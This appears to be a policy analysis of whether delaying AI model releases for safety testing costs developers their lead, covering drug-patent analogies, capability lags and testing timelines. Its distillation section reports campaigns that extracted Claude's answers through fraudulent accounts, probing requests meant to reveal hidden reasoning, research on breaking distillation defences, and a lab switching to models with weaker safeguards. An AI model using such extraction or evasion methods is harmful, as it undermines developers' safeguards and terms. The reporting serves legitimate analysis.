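Only time after the patent's grant counts, and the company loses credit for any time it didn't work diligently. The extension can't exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent life after approval. Until it reaches one of those limits, each month of trials adds half a month to the extension, and each month of review adds a full month. A company that spends six years on trials and one year in review therefore gets four years back.

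The same Act created a second kind of protection, which doesn't depend on patents. For five years after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, generic manufacturers usually can't apply to sell a copy using the original company's trials as evidence, though they can apply after four years if they challenge a patent. Biological drugs get 12 years before the FDA can approve a close copy. This *data exclusivity* begins at approval, so longer testing doesn't shorten it.

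Protection that starts at approval can make delay attractive. Fowler (2020) studied new versions of existing drugs, which get their own fixed exclusive period. A company may delay a new version so that its protection outlasts the original's, and it has more reason to do so when the new version would mostly take sales from the old one.

All this protects a company from copiers but helps it little against rivals developing their own drugs. A generic manufacturer has to wait years, while a rival with a different molecule and its own trials can launch the day after the leader. DiMasi and Paquette cite an average effective patent life of 11 to 12 years. The median first-in-class drug of the late 1990s faced a competitor from its class after about a tenth of that time. If a company loses eight months of its lead over such a competitor to testing, the Act doesn't restore them.

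AI developers lack even the protection against copiers that drug makers have. Patent term restoration covers drugs, medical devices and a few other products that need regulatory approval, but not software. There is also no law that gives a developer an exclusive period starting when it releases a model, so a developer that spends four months on safety tests gets none of that time back.

### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

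The cost of waiting also puts pressure on regulators. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the FDA has aimed to decide on most applications by a target date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks before these deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

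Companies withdraw so few drugs that these estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the same journal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three new co-authors again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline.

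Doubtful drugs could also pile up near the deadline without any rushing, because the FDA naturally takes longer to review them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) provide some evidence against this explanation in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, which looks at calendar dates that are unrelated to how doubtful a drug is. They found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that the drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths.

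Faster review isn't necessarily more dangerous, though. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry Funding of the FDA*, found no significant difference between the withdrawal rates of drugs approved before and after the fees began, although reviews had become much quicker. The fees paid for more reviewers, who could do the same work in less time. The danger may come from having to finish a review by a set date.

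Two drugs on DiMasi and Paquette's list were approved quickly and later withdrawn over safety problems. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Rezulin in January 1997, within the six months it allows for a priority review, and Rezulin had a 2.3-year lead over the next drug in its class, Avandia. But Rezulin caused liver failure in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from the US market in March 2000, leaving the class to Avandia and another follower, Actos. Vioxx, the painkiller that arrived less than five months after Celebrex, also had a six-month review. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

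A few more weeks of review might not have revealed Vioxx's risks, because the evidence that led to its withdrawal came from a trial that followed patients for up to three years. But a deadline makes it harder for reviewers to ask for more evidence when something looks wrong. An AI developer that announces a launch date before finishing its tests puts its testers in a similar position. Toner's standard of "enough time" would avoid this, but customers and investors would have no firm date to plan around.

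## How long are AI leads, and how long does testing take?

Leads and tests are both much shorter in AI than in the older industries. Since August 2025, American rivals have taken about two months, on average, to release a model that matches a leading American developer's, and Chinese developers have taken six or seven months. Outside evaluators usually get a model for one to three weeks before its release. A delay of that length is a small part of the lead over Chinese developers but can be a large part of the lead over the closest American rival.

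### Turning scores into months

A gap in benchmark scores doesn't directly show how many months the leader is ahead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A follower might still need half a year to close a gap that small. To measure a lead in months, researchers find when the leader reached the follower's current score. If Birch's new model does as well in July as Alder's did in March, Birch is four months behind.

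This requires a scale that lasts for years, and models soon get nearly full marks on any single benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It assumes that each model has one general level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

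expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch AI estimates capabilities and difficulties together from the available results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch found that the best score on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, a one-point gain takes about 26 days.

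The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Epoch gives it 157.3 points. OpenAI had passed 156 points on 5 February with GPT-5.3 Codex and 158 on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

That is a backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes it from the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A developer considering a delay cares more about the forward-looking lag, but nobody can observe it until the follower reaches that level. By extending recent trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly 8½ to 11 months after its limited release in April 2026, about twice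 the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3.

### Open-weight and Chinese followers

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones (whose developers don't release the weights) in October 2025 and again in May 2026. It separately compared Chinese models with American ones. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, adds lags for some skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

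| Comparison | Lag | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American, overall | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | from 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 4 to 7 months | mid-2026 | AISI |
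| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, judging furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models were three months behind and Chinese models seven, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 were American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Another is that the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 came 14 months after it, which raises the Chinese average.

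The estimated lag also depends heavily on how a match is defined. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not *significantly* better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This test favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six. The average difference in score was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart.

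AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks on a computer network, it matched a model almost seven months older. Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI warns against using these results to predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's later estimate uses different tests and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap has grown since AISI's tests.

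Followers may be catching up faster than they used to. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the time open models take to match closed ones has halved with each era of AI. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools), pick the benchmarks that mattered in each era, and measure how long open models took to match that era's first leading closed model. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, when an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5.

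It's unclear whether open-weight developers are getting closer. Three eras are very little to base a trend on, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks themselves. They also report that open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and six months is well over half of 8.5. Epoch's average rose slightly between its two estimates. A developer can also match the first model of an era and still be behind the leader. OpenAI, for example, had already released o3 by the time DeepSeek matched o1-preview.

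Benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse relative to closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. A likely reason is that their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Kimi K3's standing varies greatly with the test. It beat the seven-week-old Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01. But in early results on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. On the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 put it only about six weeks behind. It scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined measure, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

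AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the most out of them. That error would make the follower look further behind than it is.

### The leading American developers

Epoch AI's dated scores also give a simple measure of the leads among American developers. For each model that set a new ECI record from August 2025 to August 2026, the table shows how many days passed before a competitor released a model within one point of its score, the same margin that Epoch used for the United States and China.

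| Record-setting model | Released | First American rival to match it | First Chinese developer to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Google, 103 days | Alibaba, 236 days |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Google, 42 days | Alibaba, 175 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, 23 days | Alibaba, 182 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, 56 days | Moonshot, 217 days |
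| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Anthropic, 70 days | Moonshot, 161 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Anthropic, 84 days | none by 13 August |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Anthropic, 47 days | none by 13 August |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | none by 13 August | none by 13 August |

An American rival took 61 days on average to match a record, and a Chinese developer took 194. Both averages are probably too low, because they leave out records that nobody had matched yet. The American average fits Amodei's description of American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

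The individual numbers are rough. If a match requires an equal or higher score, the American average rises from 61 days to 78. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166 points, and three points correspond to eleven weeks of progress, which is longer than the 61-day average lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point and a half of Fable 5 after only a month, and a slightly looser rule would count that as a match.

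New models also come out often. The records in the table are 44 days apart on average. Cloutier and colleagues count a release from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 before that. A model held back for two months may therefore no longer be the best available when it comes out. Even a new flagship doesn't always take the lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Artificial Analysis index in second place in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

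Suppose the developer of each record-setting model had released it later, while every competitor kept to its actual dates. With a one-week delay, all seven matched models would have kept their leads. With a four-week delay, only Gemini 3 Pro would have lost its lead, since OpenAI matched it after 23 days. With a 60-day delay, rivals would have matched four of the seven before they came out.

A company can keep first place for longer than any one of its models does. OpenAI held the ECI record for 180 days, from 11 December 2025 until 9 June 2026, by releasing one record-setting model after another. If it had released every model four weeks later, without slowing its research, it would still have held the record for 152 days. It would have lost only the first four weeks, as in the earlier example of a release-only delay. But its margin would have been tiny in February, when Anthropic's Claude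 Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro.

### How long do outside evaluators get?

Developers rarely publish how long they spend testing a model, but they sometimes say how long outside testers had access to it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these statements from developers' *system cards* (the safety reports published with their models) and from METR's reports. An AI model did much of the research and the list's author spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

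| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | invited experts | about 2½ months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | about 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week |
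| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 release, but it didn't say how long they had the model. The 2½-month figure for GPT-4o is also inferred from the dates when testing began and the model came out. Those experts worked with several unfinished versions, so much of their testing happened during development.

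The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same minimum as often necessary for substantially new systems. Of the evaluations since o1-preview in the table, only METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 came close to four weeks. Apollo Research first got a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

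These periods aren't release delays, and the full wait between training and release can be much longer. Cloutier and colleagues put the time from the end of training to release at 218 days for GPT-4. Assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, they put the time from then until the release of Fable at 114 days.

### How much of a lead would testing use up?

The next table divides the length of a delay by the length of a lead. It uses the 61-day average for a close American rival and the 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for the closest race in the past year. The other leads are Epoch's averages of four months over open-weight models and seven months over Chinese models.

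| Delay | Closest American race (23 days) | Average American rival (61 days) | Open-weight follower (4 months) | Chinese developer (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 weeks, as for METR's work on GPT-5 | 91% | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 4 weeks, as in the EU code | 122% | 46% | 23% | 13% |
| 3 months | 396% | 149% | 75% | 43% |

(A figure above 100 percent means that the follower would release first.)

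Under Epoch's stricter definition of a match, open-weight models are six months behind, so four weeks would use up 15 percent of the lead rather than 23 percent.

A developer that gives outsiders the full 20 business days to test its model therefore risks losing almost half of a typical lead over an American rival, and sometimes all of it, but about an eighth of its lead over China. These figures are upper limits on the loss of release lead, because they assume the rival does not test its own model or need to learn from the leader's.

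These leads may be wrong because they all compare *released* models. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Judging by public releases, Anthropic was 47 days behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring of 2026. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, two months before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at about 161, almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro's. Anthropic may have been ahead, depending on when OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro in-house.

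Published leads also already include the effect of developers' current delays. If American companies test for a month longer than Chinese ones, as scaling01 thinks possible, a release lead of seven months corresponds to a capability lead of eight. The percentages in the table therefore apply to testing that a developer adds to its usual practice. If it already tests each model for three weeks, moving to the EU's four would delay a release by at most one more week, or about 11 percent of an average lead over an American rival.

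## How much do rivals learn from a released model?

Training on a released model's answers probably saves a follower a good deal of computing power, but not enough to make up for having only a tenth of the leader's. A delay postpones this kind of learning, because outsiders can't train on an unreleased model's answers. But rivals can also learn from other released models, published research and the leader's former staff.

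### How distillation works

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes distillation as training a *student* model on the outputs of a more powerful *teacher* so that the student replicates what the teacher can do. The student's developer has the teacher answer a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and then filters the answers, for example by running each program and throwing out the ones that fail.

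The remaining answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, become training examples. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's wording more likely. The developer usually continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, and the teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts.

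Reinforcement learning matters because copied answers prepare a student model poorly for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that these answers show what the teacher did, but not how the student can recover from its own mistakes. A student that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a wrong one would finish 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 13 percent of 200-step tasks.

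### How much computing power does it save?

One example is the January 2025 release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 training examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

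| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total.)

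The largest student scored fairly close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25 percent that guessing would yield.

The Qwen models had some ability before they saw any of R1's answers, so these scores don't show how much distillation added. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundred-fold on MATH. This gap suggests that distillation helps much more with some skills than with others.

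The evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so six-fold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold.

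Many followers have a larger compute gap than distillation would close. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a ten-fold disadvantage shrinks to a little over three-fold. If it makes that compute go six times as far, the leader still has the equivalent of 1.7 times as much. The follower also has to pay for its own reinforcement learning, and the leader can distil its own models to make cheaper ones.

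### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger figures.

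| Developer | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
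| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a disclosure to a US House committee, according to Just Security. A joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accuses six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

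Anthropic based its accusations on account records and technical traces that outsiders can't check. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on advanced chips. In its February statement, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Still, it says other companies in the industry observed some of the same activity.

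Even if every figure is right, the volumes don't show how much the Chinese models improved. Some of the exchanges weren't mainly for training. Anthropic says, for instance, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers, though they also kept at least some of those answers for training.

The February figures suggest that Claude could have helped MiniMax considerably, but they are weak evidence that it did much for DeepSeek. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the same rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek come to only 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek generated itself with R1.

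The agencies don't estimate the effect in their advisory either, beyond saying that development becomes significantly quicker and cheaper. They are also slightly imprecise in listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, and those two models came out that August and September, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

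### Did distillation produce Kimi K3?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the hardest case to settle, because it came so close to the leading American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, argued in his newsletter Interconnects that distillation from American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

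These claims don't contradict each other. Moonshot might have used a lot of Fable's answers and gained little from them. The dates favour Lambert on this point, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Moonshot could have fine-tuned a model in that time, but it must have done much of the work on a model as large as Kimi K3 before then. (It could have used older Claude models for longer. In fact, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable that it recounts is Zhipu's.)

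Lambert gives a technical reason for his view in *Open models recap*, a July podcast with Florian Brand. He says answers from Claude make excellent material for supervised fine-tuning, but developers now get more of their improvement from reinforcement learning. A large reinforcement learning run can involve tens of millions of attempts. Having a model like Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow, and might work no better than a grader the developer built for the purpose.

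A stronger teacher model also doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert says researchers have repeatedly tried to improve a leading open set of reasoning examples by replacing its old teacher, QwQ-32B, with a much stronger model, and that this hasn't reliably worked. He thinks a follower can use a leader's answers to get started in an area where the leader is especially good, and gain "a few months" there. He opposes restrictions on distillation, so he isn't neutral, but he has more hands-on experience with the method than most people who argue about it.

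Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its answers. Thinking Machines, an American company, tried something similar with an earlier Kimi model. It used answers from Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Interconnects rates Inkling as strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. This is weak evidence, though, because it is only one model and Thinking Machines may have used only a small amount of Kimi's output.

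Moonshot had other ways to improve. It attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 to changes in the model's design and training. Chinese developers may also have more computing power than official chip sales suggest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

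Benchmark scores can't separate these causes. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges this, even though SCSP, a Washington think tank, is pressing for a stronger response to distillation. A better test would train the same model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a comparison for a frontier model, because the company would have to show how it got the answers.

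### What else does a release give away?

A release also shows rivals that something is possible, which may persuade them to invest in it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had this effect after it did very well in a competition in late 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80 percent on one accuracy measure used in that competition, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

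The academics did this without having AlphaFold 2. They knew some general features of its design, but DeepMind published the full method only on the day their own paper came out. Announcing an impressive result can therefore prompt rivals to start trying to match it, even if the company holds the model back. Complete secrecy would delay this, but a developer that needs outside testers, or wants to warn people about a dangerous ability, can't always keep its results secret.

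OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, set off a similar race. OpenAI hid its full reasoning from customers, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview of o1, and other companies released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Since US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models for R1, this case doesn't show how far a follower could get from the idea alone.

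Release dates can also make copying look slower than it was. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reproduced the reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. If the claim is true, copying the method took about two weeks, and Anthropic spent most of the five months between the releases on something else.

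Rivals can also learn from how a model behaves. For example, the speed at which a model produces text gives a rough idea of its size, and Epoch AI used this to infer that OpenAI's mini models are several times smaller than the originals. Rivals can use a released model in their own research too. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime used Claude to write the software for distilling it.

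### What does holding a model back prevent?

A release delay postpones some of this learning and has little effect on the rest.

| What the rival learns from | What it needs | Effect of a release delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | access to the model | postponed |
| The model's help with research | access to the model | postponed |
| Proof that something can be done | a release, an announcement or a rumour | postponed only if the result stays secret |
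| Technical details | a publication | depends on when the developer publishes |
| Staff moves and gossip | people who know the work | continues |
| Stolen weights | a security failure | continues, unless the developer uses the time to improve security |

The best evidence that withholding a model prevents distillation comes from Anthropic. Between February and September, it found distillation campaigns that collected almost 190 million exchanges from models anyone could buy, but none that targeted Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but the difference is large.

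Rivals also start querying a new model soon after they get access. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A month's delay therefore makes a rival like MiniMax wait about a month longer for the new model's answers.

That doesn't mean the rival's next model will come out a month later. The earlier example of Alder and Birch treated copying and independent research as separate routes, but distillation is usually one step in a follower's own project. Suppose Birch finishes pretraining two months after Alder finishes its model. Birch then needs two more months to finish its own model, or one if it can use answers from Alder's.

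| Alder releases at month | Birch arrives at month | Release lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the first two months of delay shortens Alder's release lead by a month, because Birch isn't yet ready to use the model's answers. The third month doesn't shorten the lead, because it also delays Birch by a month. After that, Birch finishes without Alder's help, so further delay no longer slows it. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that a short delay slows a follower only if the follower is ready to use the model during that time.

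While one model is unavailable, a follower can also learn from the leader's previous model or a competitor's latest one, so the delay denies it only the extra benefit of learning from the newest model instead of the next best one. According to Brand, nobody outside the companies knows how large that benefit is. It could be small if, as Lambert says, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

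This uncertainty also affects the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American developers halted. If Lambert is right about distillation, China could catch up sooner, and withholding American models would slow China less.

Delaying a release doesn't stop researchers from taking ideas to competitors when they change jobs, as when OpenAI staff moved to the French developer Mistral. Researchers also move from competitors to the leading companies, which can usually pay more. Epoch AI doubts that such leakage could make up for a ten-fold difference in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they already knew what worked. Even a company that learned the leader's whole method on the day of release might need three months to train a new model with it.

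### Can a developer release a model that is hard to copy?

Many frontier models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning is valuable training material, so developers often hide it or show customers only a short summary. Another model can still learn from the summaries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model on summaries from commercial frontier models, and it gained some ability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, small students trained on summaries could do about as well as students trained on full reasoning. That experiment used models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger models a frontier developer would train.

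Another defence alters the teacher's wording to make its answers less useful for training, while keeping them useful to customers. Researchers had previously tested this method on the assumption that the student would give every answer equal weight. Allouah and colleagues let the student concentrate on the most useful answers, and its accuracy on mathematics problems was roughly 50 percent higher than with ordinary training on the same defended answers. The defence also slows the teacher. On one set of problems, the teacher took about 2.9 times as long as normal with the leading version, and 1.6 times as long with a faster version that Allouah and colleagues designed.

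*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* points out that how strong a defence looks also depends on how many questions the tester lets the student's developer ask. A company that can collect 150 million exchanges is a much tougher opponent than the ones in most academic tests.

Developers also try to detect distillation as it happens. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, models that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, and blocks requests and closes accounts when it is confident they are part of a distillation campaign. It strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5, and in September it included anti-distillation classifiers in Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026).

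These measures seem to work some of the time. One Chinese developer tested more than 12,000 requests designed to reveal Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Reported distillation also rose enormously between February and September, though part of the increase could be because Anthropic got better at finding it.

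Zhipu gave up trying to distill Fable's hacking abilities because the model's cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

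## What does a leader keep and lose while its model is unreleased?

A developer that delays only a model's general release loses money before it loses any technical progress, because its staff can keep using the model for research. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how much the model helps them build its successor.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of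 the current acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be different. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

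According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. The internal models make that argument much harder to sustain.

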